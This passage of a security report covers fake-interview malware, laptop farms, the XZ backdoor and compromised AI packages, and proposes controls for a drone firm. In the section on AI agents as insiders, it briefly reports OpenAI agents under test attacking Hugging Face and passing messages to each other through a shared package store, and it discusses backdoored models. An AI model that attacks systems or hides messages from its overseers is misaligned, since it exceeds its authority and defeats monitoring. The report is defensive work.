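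The Hacker News attributes the attack to a North Korean group known as UNC1069 and names other developers whom attackers approached in a similar way. Pelle Wessman, who maintains the testing package mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast and found a convincing copy of a recording site, which displayed an error and offered an app to fix it. When Wessman refused to run the app, the attackers asked Wessman to type a command instead. After a second refusal, they erased the conversation and cut off contact. Jean Burellier, who works on the Node.js platform, declined a supposed Teams update and suggested another time for the call. The attackers removed Burellier from their Slack workspaces.

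Declining to install something at a caller's request was enough to protect these developers, even if they had not seen through the disguise. Nobody can work out the trick's success rate from this story, because people who fell for it and never noticed would not have come forward.

Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, argues that two-factor login makes no difference once the trojan is on the machine. A second factor, such as a code from a phone, protects the login, but the trojan can steal a session that the developer has already opened. Saayman afterwards reset all devices and credentials and changed how the project publishes releases, which suggests there was room for improvement, although VentureBeat writes that axios had already adopted every defence that security experts recommended. Better publishing rules can limit what an attacker does with a compromised laptop,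 but they won't prevent the compromise.

### Coding tests that carry malware

Fake job interviews make it easier to trick programmers into running malware, because real employers also ask candidates to download and run a project. On 18 September 2026, seven police, security and intelligence agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany issued a joint advisory about a North Korean group called WaterPlum, also known as Contagious Interview. According to the advisory, as reported in *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026), the group's malware had reached at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries. The group had also emptied more than 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets or stolen their credentials, and had sent about $10.7 million to North Korea.

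Its members pose as employers, often from real AI or cryptocurrency companies, and find developers through social media, job boards and freelance marketplaces. They ask the applicant to complete a coding assignment or fix a supposed fault in the video interview, and either task involves running a file. Some of the projects are for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* explains that these projects run the attackers' code as soon as the applicant clicks to trust the folder, before the test begins.

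The proceeds come to roughly $360 per infected device. Even if every wallet belonged to a different victim, three in four devices yielded no wallet. Many of those devices presumably belong to programmers with other things worth stealing. ITPro's *Freelance tech pros beware* quotes the advisory's warning that infections give the group a way into developers' employers, "enabling espionage, intellectual property theft" and further movement through company networks.

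The simplest way for the infection to reach an employer is for an employee to take the test on a work laptop. In January 2026 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported on the same group, and KnowBe4's *North Korean Hackers Target Job Seekers With Phony Interviews* quotes its conclusion that candidates had "in several cases" probably run the malicious code on corporate devices. That is few compared with the at least 3,136 internet addresses that, according to MEXC, the attackers targeted while Recorded Future was watching. But many of the affected organisations worked in software development and IT services, so one infected laptop could endanger their clients too.

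Personal computers are also a risk, because many developers save work passwords in their browsers at home or check work email there. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) describes an earlier campaign with the same malware in which the attackers kept their access in the hope that the victim would find a job at another technology firm. A new employee's personal computer can therefore already be compromised on the first day, which is a good reason to issue company laptops and forbid work on personal ones.

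Greig notes that North Korean groups have used fake recruitment against the defence industry since 2020, and that their targets have included European drone makers. Attackers sometimes make the first contact. SC Media reports that a similar group sent more than 250 recruiting emails to nearly 100 companies over six weeks in April and May 2026. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) warns that North Koreans also apply for jobs under false identities, and the advisory links some of WaterPlum's members to that scheme.

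### Checking a stranger

Most warning signs have innocent explanations. A developer who treated each one as proof of spying would soon give up, so it helps to pair each sign with a small, specific action.

| What happens | Why it may be innocent | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter offers far more than the usual pay | Specialists are scarce | Asks the company, through its own website, whether the job exists |
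| A consulting client wants to know how the employer's product works | Investors pay for market research | Declines to discuss the employer and tells the security team |
| A caller wants something installed before the meeting can go on | Meeting software does go out of date | Leaves and sends a link to a meeting of their own |
| A coding test arrives as a project to download and run | Many employers do this | Runs it only on a separate machine |
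| A new contact wants to move to an encrypted app at once | Some people prefer such apps | Keeps the first messages and checks the person's identity before replying |

Checking through a second channel means contacting the supposed sender by a route the sender did not supply. The developer looks up the company's website, finds a telephone number or general address there and asks whether this person works for the company and sent the message. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea used job interviews to deploy malware on 30,000 devices* gives job applicants the same advice. The check takes a few minutes, but it fails if the developer uses the number in the suspicious email or accepts the Slack workspace as confirmation, because the attackers set up both. A familiar face on a video call is also weak evidence now, because people can fake one with AI.

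Checking through a second channel would probably have exposed the false founder who wrote to Saayman, since the real company could have said it had sent no invitation. It would not help against a real consulting firm that works for a foreign client. In that case, the developer has to judge the questions. Someone who asks what the drone's camera misses at dusk should get no answer, even if their company is real.

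The separate machine is for any code that a stranger supplies. It can be a cheap laptop or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and can be deleted afterwards. Microsoft also recommends using an isolated environment rather than a work computer for interview projects, according to VPN Central's *North Korea-linked WaterPlum used new StoatWaffle malware in VSCode supply chain campaign*. The machine must hold no work files, saved passwords or keys, and must not connect to the company's network. Developers often log in to their usual accounts on it for convenience, which allows any malware there to steal those logins.

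The WaterPlum advisory suggests a weaker measure for Visual Studio Code, which is to open unknown projects in Restricted Mode and read the file that lists automatic tasks before allowing anything to run. This blocks code that starts by itself, but it does not protect applicants once they run the program, as the test usually requires.

An employee who is secretly looking for another job will not ask their manager for a separate laptop to take another firm's test on. The obvious alternative is their work laptop, which may explain some of Recorded Future's cases. The drone firm could let every engineer start a disposable virtual machine without giving a reason. That would cost little and would protect the firm when engineers take these tests in secret.

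### What training can do

Many companies rely on awareness training to teach staff to spot deception. The best trials of this training concern phishing, meaning emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, and they show little benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months. Trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. Having recently taken the annual security course made no significant difference.

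*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2022) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Staff who clicked on a simulated phishing email and then saw a training page did not become more resistant to phishing, and may have become more careless. Warnings on suspicious emails worked, and a button for reporting such emails let the company detect new campaigns quickly without overloading the people who read the reports.

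Neither experiment tested programmers or an approach that lasted for weeks. But someone who cannot spot a crude email after a course is very unlikely to spot a cloned company with a working Slack, so a firm should expect little from teaching people to recognise fakes. It can instead use the hour to have staff rehearse a few fixed actions, above all leaving any call in which someone asks them to install something. Leaving the call saved Wessman and Burellier, although no trial seems to have tested whether such rehearsal works.

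### Reporting an approach

Reports are valuable because attackers reuse the same stories. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of reporting a strange message. If 20 developers get the same message, the chance that at least one reports it is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If the attackers write to only one developer, as with Saayman's tailored invitation, the chance is 10%. The firm must therefore persuade each developer to report more often, especially those whose accounts can publish software.

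Fear of blame discourages developers from reporting. A developer who has just installed a strange update may hope that nothing happened, and one who was interviewing for another job at the time has a second reason to keep quiet. The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for being deceived, reporting late or looking for another job. The promise can't cover people who knowingly sold secrets, but the company should still encourage them to come forward early, when they have taken one payment and are frightened about the next. A lawyer should decide beforehand what the company can offer them.

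Reporting must also be easy. The drone firm needs one address and one telephone number, both answered by a named person who is nobody's line manager. A developer should be able to report in two minutes by forwarding the message and saying whether they opened, ran or typed anything. If 25 developers each sent one report a month and each report took ten minutes to read, reading them would take about four hours a month. Most reports will be false alarms, and the person who reads them should thank people for those too.

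The security team first finds out whether anything ran on the developer's computer. If something did, the team acts quickly, without waiting to be certain. It disconnects the computer from the network but does not wipe it, because investigators will need what is on it. The team cancels the developer's passwords, tokens and open sessions from a different machine, because changing passwords on the infected one would give the new ones to the attacker. It then checks everything that the developer's accounts have published or changed since the first contact.

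If no malicious code ran, the team has more time. It saves the messages, profile names, links and files promptly because the sender may delete them, as the attackers did with Wessman and Burellier. It searches the company's mail for the same sender or wording, and asks the other developers privately whether the same people have contacted them. It then warns the staff with a short description of the attackers' story, tells the company whose name the attackers used, and reports the false accounts to the platform.

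A developer who suspects that someone is trying to recruit them as a spy should stop replying, keep all messages and other records, and tell only the security team, since the recruiter may have other contacts inside the firm. The team should report the matter to the national security service or the police. In the United States this is usually the FBI, and a cleared contractor must also inform the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The firm should not ask the developer to pretend to cooperate so that it can learn more. A developer without training may reveal real secrets, come to harm, or disrupt an investigation that the authorities have already begun.

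Every report, including false alarms, goes on the list of unexplained events that the assessors use for their scores. If three engineers who work on the camera hear from three different "consultants" in the same month, the assessors should raise their estimate of the likelihood of recruitment, even though each message looked harmless on its own.

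## Granting and limiting trusted access

Precautions against outsiders offer little protection once an outsider has joined the staff, so a company has to decide whom to admit and how much any one person may do alone. Even thoroughly vetted people need limits, because an attacker can take over an honest person's account, as happened to the maintainer of axios.

### False applicants

Thousands of North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs abroad under false identities. A worker in China might apply under a real American's name. Once hired, the worker has the employer send a laptop to a paid helper in the United States, who keeps it running at home so that the worker can operate it from China. Investigators call a home used this way a laptop farm. According to CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), the workers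 could not receive the employer's equipment, get past location checks or pass identity verification without laptop farms.

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, where agents seized about 187 devices, and charges against 14 people. VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme* makes clear that the charges come from a separate case in Ohio. The Ohio scheme affected more than 70 companies and sent about $3 million to North Korea. North Korean IT worker schemes raised nearly $800 million in total in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. Nobody knows how many of these workers are employed now, but Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* reports that CrowdStrike alone found about two new cases a day in September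 2026.

The Ohio proceeds come to about $43,000 per company, which looks more like wages than the price of stolen designs. But the workers also take data. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says that most of them must record their screens to prove to their superiors that they are working. Some have planted malware or threatened to leak files after losing the job. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme in which someone abroad spent more than two months in 2024 copying files, some of them export-controlled, from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The imagined drone firm would be a similar target.

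When someone applies, the employer can compare their photograph, telephone number and address with their public profiles, and confirm their history directly with former employers and universities. The FBI recommended both checks in July 2025. A stolen identity can still pass, because its real owner did attend the university. Some people who help fraudulent applicants rent out their own professional profiles, which have years of genuine activity. Lists of banned names are no substitute for these checks. One broker managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department, and a ban can shut out the person whose name was stolen.

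The FBI advises employers to insist on video interviews with an unobscured background. They can ask the applicant to point the camera out of the window and describe the area, or to wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt an AI-generated image. They should also save a picture, since the person who does the work may not be the person they interviewed. In the Ohio case, according to the indictment, conspirators told a helper to hire an actor to attend an in-person interview. One false employee avoided appearing on camera by presenting a form supposedly signed by a psychologist. Some honest applicants have such a form too, so employers should offer them another way to prove who they are.

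In 2025 the FBI also suggested in-person fingerprinting or drug tests. By October 2026 the workers were paying Americans to take both for them. These tests are still useful if someone checks that the same person appears at the interview, the test and the first day of work.

The employer should send the laptop only to the address on the employee's identity documents, and keep the account closed until the background check is complete. A small firm can do better by having each new employee collect the laptop in person and comparing their face with the saved picture. This takes a day of travel. It would stop most workers who use a helper only to receive parcels, but not those who hired an actor for the interview and can hire the same one again.

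At first login, the employer can look for remote-desktop programs and for KVM devices, small boxes that let someone operate a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse from elsewhere. Location checks do little because the laptop is in the United States. Looking for many staff at one address may also fail, because the FBI says the workers now use more laptop farms with fewer laptops at each. This fits the seizures, which averaged about nine devices per location in searches in 2024 and fewer than five in Texas. An unannounced video call in the first week, about code the employee wrote the day before, tests whether the employee looks like the person who was hired and understands the work.

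The firm should require the same checks from agencies that supply its contractors. Even then, impostors may be hard to identify, because some North Koreans now pass the work to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria.

### XZ Utils: trust earned over two years

Open-source projects often give strangers access without meeting them or checking their identity. They judge people by their work, and the person who put a backdoor into XZ Utils had done good work for about two years.

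Lasse Collin maintained the xz compression package as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch, or proposed change to the code, in October 2021, followed by others that still look harmless in hindsight. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress on the project's mailing list. Kumar said nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing part of the project to someone else. A week later Collin called Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so Kumar and Ens were probably invented to push Collin into sharing control.

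Tan took on more responsibility for the project, as a helpful maintainer might have. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. Tan then arranged to receive the reports from a Google service that tests open-source software for faults, and later moved the project's website to a place Tan controlled.

Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, hiding most of it in the project's compressed test files, which nobody expected to be readable. The script that unpacked it was only in the release file, the bundle that Linux distributions download and build from, so people reading the public source code could not see it. Release files normally contain a few generated scripts that the public source lacks, so an extra one did not look odd. On affected machines, the backdoor let the attacker run any command through SSH, the standard remote-login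 service, without logging in.

The software developer Andres Freund, who was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because it slowed logins. His message *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) describes logins that used too much processing power on a pre-release version of Debian Linux. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. Freund traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first bad release. A faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. By then, few distributions had put the bad release into their finished versions, although Tan and others had been urging them to hurry.

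Limits on Tan's access reduced the damage. Collin, writing as Larhzu, explains in *xz backdoor* that Tan had access only to what the project kept on the hosting site GitHub. Collin alone controlled the original website and its copy of the code, and he moved the project back there. If the project had allowed only an automated program to make release files, directly from the public source, Tan would have had to put the script where others could read it.

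Approval by a second maintainer would have been less reliable, because an attacker with two accounts can approve their own work. A contributor called Hans Jansen supplied a change that the backdoor later depended on, which Collin reworked and Tan merged. Three names were involved, but "Jansen" otherwise appeared only to promote the backdoored release and was probably another invented identity. The second approver should therefore be someone whose identity the project has confirmed.

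Attackers may have tried this elsewhere. In April 2024, Ginn and Arasaratnam described a similar approach to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*. The Record reports that the foundation gave the people who contacted it no special access and found suspicious patterns at two other projects. ITPro's *Fears over copycat XZ-style attacks mount as open source devs targeted* lists warning signs, including unknown people who ask to become maintainers and other unknown people who vouch for them. Impatient users are common and usually genuine, so a maintainer needs a rule that doesn't depend on spotting the fakes: complaints are never a reason to give someone publishing rights sooner. A company that relies on a package with one exhausted maintainer could also lend an engineer for a day a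 month.

### Limiting what one person can do

Least privilege means an account can do only what its owner's current task requires, and only while the task lasts. At the drone firm, a labeller can add labels but cannot delete pictures, and an engineer who trains the vision model cannot send software to drones. Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second person has examined and accepted it. Separation of duties gives different steps to different people, so whoever trains a model does not also run the acceptance test and sign the result.

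A tamper-resistant log records who did what, in a place where those people cannot edit it. Each entry can include the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. An administrator could still recalculate every later hash, so the firm sends the latest one each evening to an outsider, such as its accountant. To hide a change, someone would then have to alter the accountant's copy as well.

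These rules are familiar for ordinary code, but an autonomous system's behaviour also depends on its data, its weights and, if it includes a language model, its system prompt (the written instructions the model receives before each conversation).

| | Who can change it | What the second person checks | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The training team | Every changed line | A deliberate fault that looks like a mistake |
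| Datasets | The data team, which can add files but not overwrite them | The source and number of new pictures, and a random sample | A few altered pictures among thousands |
| Weights | Only the training program's own account | The hash against the logged training run, and the test results | Hidden behaviour that the tests do not trigger |
| System prompt | Two or three named people | The whole text | An unexpected reaction to the wording |

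The datasets are the weak point. If an insider alters 500 of 50,000 pictures, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^200). If the insider alters 50, the chance falls to 18%. In either case, the reviewer still has to notice that something is wrong with the picture. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that AI companies vet the data for later training less strictly than data from the public internet, because the companies expect poisoning to come from outside.

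Read access needs limits as well. Linwei Ding copied files at Google without changing any, so two-person approval for changes would not have stopped him. The drone firm can let engineers run jobs on the weights without letting them download the file.

The rules take time to follow. If 25 developers each make three changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, each developer spends half an hour a day reviewing. Tired reviewers start approving changes without reading them. The firm can measure this by occasionally submitting a change with a harmless planted fault and counting how many reviewers find it.

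### The unauthorised changes to Grok

System prompts are easy to neglect because they look like ordinary text and take effect within minutes. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed it.

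On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, keep a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and publish the prompts on GitHub.

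These accounts come from xAI itself. The company did not publicly name the person responsible for the May change, and outsiders could not examine its logs, so they cannot rule out that someone senior ordered it. If the accounts are accurate, the May incident is more worrying, because one person got round a review process that xAI already had. Employees can bypass a written policy, so the server that supplies the prompt should reject any version without two valid approvals, and nobody who writes prompts should be able to change that server's settings.

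Publishing the prompt lets many more people look for bad instructions, as users did in February, but they also need some assurance that the published text is the one in use. Approval does not guarantee good judgement either. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a software update that had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. The company did not call that update unauthorised.

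### Executives who can override the controls

Few employees will refuse a direct order from the chief executive to skip a review. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of what can go wrong when leaders are not accountable. They expect an AI company's leaders to be most tempted to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty just after a sudden leap in capability, before anyone outside the company understands what the model can do.

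Executives should have no special technical access, because a chief executive's job doesn't require the ability to edit weights or prompts. The drone firm's founder, who probably set up its computers, should hand over the administrator's password and keep an ordinary account.

A firm may need to withdraw a dangerous update at night, when the second approver is asleep. It can let one person stop or reverse a change while still requiring two to introduce a new one. If it also needs an emergency override for new changes, the override should expire after about an hour and automatically alert someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as an independent board member. That person should also receive the log's daily hash.

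A chief executive can still replace the approvers with loyalists or order engineers to rebuild the system without the controls. But either move takes longer and involves more people, any of whom might object or report it. In a company whose founder controls the board, protection may have to come from a customer's right to inspect the log, which the army could write into the drone contract.

### AI agents with accounts of their own

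Most insider-risk policies cover only people. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that many US government rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", although AI models now work on classified networks. They define an insider as anyone with authorised access whose actions can cause harm, intentionally or not, and argue that a model can meet both conditions. They want the government to test whether each model misuses its access in the setting where it will work, to monitor it continuously, and to decide in advance which behaviour will lead to it losing that access.

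They add that misbehaviour in a laboratory test does not show that a model will misbehave in real use. The case for these precautions became much stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were also being tested carried out a real attack on Hugging Face.

Models differ from people in ways that matter for defence, although Pistillo and colleagues call the risks from the two "functionally indistinguishable". A company can test a model thousands of times before giving it an account, and can restrict it to a single folder without offending it. But prison and dismissal don't threaten a model the way they threaten an employee. If one copy of a model has a backdoor, so do all the others, so two agents running the same model should never count as two approvers.

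At the drone firm, each agent has its own account instead of using an engineer's, so the log shows which agent or engineer acted. An agent's credentials expire when its task ends. It can propose changes but cannot approve or publish them, and it has no access to the log. A named employee can suspend the agent immediately.

The approver must also be someone other than the engineer who gave the agent its task. Otherwise a disloyal engineer could satisfy the two-person rule alone, by having an agent write a malicious change and then approving it.

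Agents can write more code than people can read. If the firm requires people to read every line, it will lose much of the benefit of using agents or end up with reviewers who skim. It can instead have people carefully read only the parts where tampering would do the most harm, such as the build pipeline, the drone's update check and the filters on the training data. A different company's model can review the rest, though a fault in an unimportant part may still help an attacker reach an important one.

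### Two spies among 2,000 staff

Limits on access apply to everyone, so the company does not have to know who is disloyal. Many security teams also want to identify disloyal staff, using background questionnaires or software that looks for unusual behaviour. Suppose a company with 2,000 staff has two spies, and its screening flags 90% of spies and 5% of innocent people. On average, it flags 1.8 spies (0.9 × 2) and about 100 innocent people (0.05 × 1,998), so a flagged employee has about a 98% chance of being innocent.

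Most people on the list are innocent because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to so many people. Improving the detection of spies from 90% to 100% would add only 0.2 spies to the list. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% would leave about two innocent people alongside 1.8 spies, which an investigator could handle. Only quite specific signs, such as the mismatch between badge and login records in Ding's case, are likely to reach such a low rate. Late hours, debts and foreign holidays will produce more false alarms than that.

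The assumed 90% detection rate is generous, and too few corporate spies are known for anyone to measure the real rate. Even at 90%, the screen would have a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two spies (1 − 0.9²), so passing it is no reason to relax the limits on anyone's access.

Screening works better on applicants for remote jobs, where impostors may be more common. If one applicant in 100 were an impostor, the same screen applied to 1,000 applicants would flag about nine impostors and 50 honest people. Most of the people flagged would still be honest, but another video call might clear them. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and excluding qualified applicants. It recommends combining several weak signs to decide who gets a closer look.

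### Nationality and the China Initiative

Narrowing the search by nationality, as some managers would, could miss spies. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that 300 of the 2,000 staff have family ties to a hostile state, and that each of them is ten times as likely to be a spy as anyone else. On average, about 1.3 of the two spies would be among the 300, and 0.7 among the other 1,700. A company that watched only the 300 would be watching about 235 people for every spy among them, and would miss more than a third of the spies. A foreign service that knew of the policy could also recruit someone outside the group.

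Under this assumption, adding nationality to the behavioural screen raises the chance that a flagged person is a spy from under 2% to about 7% for someone with the family ties, and lowers it to below 1% for everyone else. But 13 out of 14 flagged people with those ties would still be innocent, and no one knows whether the factor is really ten or two.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the best-known test of a programme organised around one country. It was meant to counter economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics over failures to disclose Chinese funding or positions. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. A judge acquitted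 Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Defenders of the initiative answer that the threat was real. In early 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau was opening a new case linked to China about twice a day. Defenders also argue that Chinese agencies prefer to approach people of Chinese heritage, so the defendants' backgrounds reflect the recruiters' choices more than the prosecutors' prejudice. The low conviction rate is partly misleading, since many defendants were in China and could not be brought to trial. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said genuine security concerns had driven its cases. He ended it because grouping them under one country's name had created the impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

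The defenders are right that a foreign state may concentrate on people it has some hold over. That is a good reason to help those employees, but the figures for the 300 show that it is a poor reason to suspect them. Suspicion also does harm that the defenders tend to leave out. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Employees who expect to be suspected are also less likely to report an approach by a foreign state.

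A drone firm with an army contract may have to ask about nationality, because US export rules restrict some technical data to citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees. The firm should apply that rule only to the files it covers and tell staff that the law requires it. Everywhere else, it should look for the same warning signs in everyone and start with the innocent explanation that is quickest to check. Questioning 102 flagged people for an hour each takes about 100 hours, whereas investigating each of them for 40 hours would take two people a year. The security team should also record how each review ended. If one group is repeatedly flagged and the reviews find nothing, the screen is picking up something other than spying, and the firm should change it.

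## Choosing packages, model files and coding assistants

The drone firm can vet its staff and restrict its AI agents, but it knows almost nothing about who wrote the software it downloads. That software normally runs with the same rights as the person or program that installs it. If an engineer can read the training pictures and change the flight code, whoever wrote a package that engineer installs gets the chance to do both.

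### Code that comes with other code

An engineer who installs one package to draw flight routes on a map may end up with thirty, because packages depend on other packages. Each package's author specifies which versions of its dependencies are acceptable. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that most of these specifications allow compatible new versions to be installed automatically. The same command can therefore install different code from one day to the next.

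Ordinary mistakes routinely spread through package dependencies. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) covers about 1.08 million npm packages, 21.6% of which had at least one known security flaw in their dependencies. Half of the flaws took almost six years to reach a public database after the first faulty version appeared. Deliberate tampering can spread the same way, and much faster if the attacker takes over a popular package.

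Attackers who want credentials have good reason to choose packages that AI developers use. A company that builds on AI models often holds keys to several model providers and tokens for the cloud accounts where it stores data and weights and rents processors. Thieves can resell this access. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's incident responders at Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers used up a victim's computing and AI allowance. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases.

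### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM connects programs to many AI models, so a computer that runs it may hold the access keys for all of them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to scan software for security faults. Attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, describes three weaknesses that let the attackers get from Trivy to LiteLLM. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could fetch a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read settings meant for other steps. Those settings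 included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. Both contained code that stole credentials. The source code on GitHub was unchanged, so anyone who reviewed it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

The maintainers say PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, but the security consultancy lilMONSTER, summarising PyPI's incident report, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. The attack could have lasted much longer without a bug in the malware that made it start copies of itself until the computer froze. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports that Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, discovered the attack while investigating one of these crashes.

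People who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version were at risk, and so were people who had never heard of it but used an AI agent framework that depended on it. BestHub counts 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and says 88% of them would have accepted the malicious version.

Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of LiteLLM and the software it needs, were not affected. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image uses fixed versions of its dependencies and did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. LiteLLM's developers had specified fixed versions for the product they shipped, but not for the scanner that checked it. Many firms probably make the same mistake, because a scanner doesn't feel like part of the product.

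Afterwards the team replaced its keys. It also began pinning its pipeline tools to specific versions, separating testing, scanning and publishing, and replacing stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones.

### Mastra, June 2026

The attack on Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, started with a person's account instead of a pipeline. Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers took over an npm account with publishing rights across the whole project and, on 17 June, used it to publish new versions of more than 140 packages. The only change to the main package was an added dependency, which imitated a date-handling package that has 57 million weekly downloads.

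The attackers had published a harmless version of the imitation about 18 hours earlier and added the malware just before they released the Mastra packages. The malware ran during installation, so developers who installed Mastra could lose their credentials even if they never used it. Microsoft noticed the attack because an automated pipeline had published the earlier versions of Mastra, but someone with an anonymous email address had published this one by hand. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to a North Korean group that overlaps with UNC1069, the group suspected of the axios attack.

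Mastra learned of the attack about two and a half hours after the first malicious release, according to Penligent, which draws on Mastra's incident report.

### Controls on packages

The simplest control is to use fewer packages. If each package had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hijacked in a given year (a made-up rate for illustration), a project with 1,000 packages would have about a 10% chance of including at least one hijacked package (1 − 0.9999^1,000). With the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted in their AI stack, the chance would be about 68%. This calculation treats hijackings as independent, though they come in clusters because one maintainer may control many packages. Still, the number of packages matters a great deal at any plausible rate.

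The drone firm can start by deleting packages that its programs no longer use. It can also write a twenty-line function itself instead of installing a package for it. It should not write its own encryption or its own decoder for camera images, because its programmers would probably introduce more security faults than they avoided.

Next, the firm fixes the exact version of every package that remains, which programmers call version pinning. A lockfile lists each package, including the indirect ones, with its version and the hash of its file. The installer rejects any file whose hash does not match. New versions reach the firm only when someone changes the lockfile, and a second person can review that change like any other.

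The hash is needed because a version number does not always identify a single file. A release on PyPI can contain several files, and maintainers used to be able to add more at any time. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). Pinning should also cover the tools in the build pipeline, as LiteLLM's experience shows. But pinning doesn't protect a firm that pins a bad version, and a firm that never updates its lockfile keeps every flaw that others have since fixed.

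The third control is a private mirror, a server where the firm keeps copies of the packages it has approved. Developers, the pipeline and AI agents install from the mirror and cannot reach the public registry. If a package turns out to be malicious, the firm can block it on the mirror and see from the server's records which computers installed it.

A mirror gives no protection if it copies everything automatically, and it can be more dangerous than the registry if it never deletes anything. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a search of PyPI's major public mirrors that found over 4,500 malicious packages. The firm's mirror should therefore check daily for packages that the registry has removed. AI agents should be able to read from the mirror but not write to it, since OpenAI's agents used a shared package store to leave each other messages.

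The firm can also scan packages before it approves them. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested its detector for 37 days on 1,596 packages used by a large multinational software company. Even at a sensitive setting, the detector raised an average of only 1.24 false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to check, a security team would spend about an hour and a half a week on them. Other detectors raise far more. In the three-month trial in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, the new detector found 219 malicious packages, which PyPI confirmed, while the older tools used for comparison raised more than 7,000 false alarms.

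The next step is to turn off install scripts, which some packages include and the installer runs automatically, often to prepare a component for the user's type of computer. The Mastra malware started this way, and Microsoft recommends disabling them. A few legitimate packages stop working without these scripts, so the firm needs a short list of exceptions.

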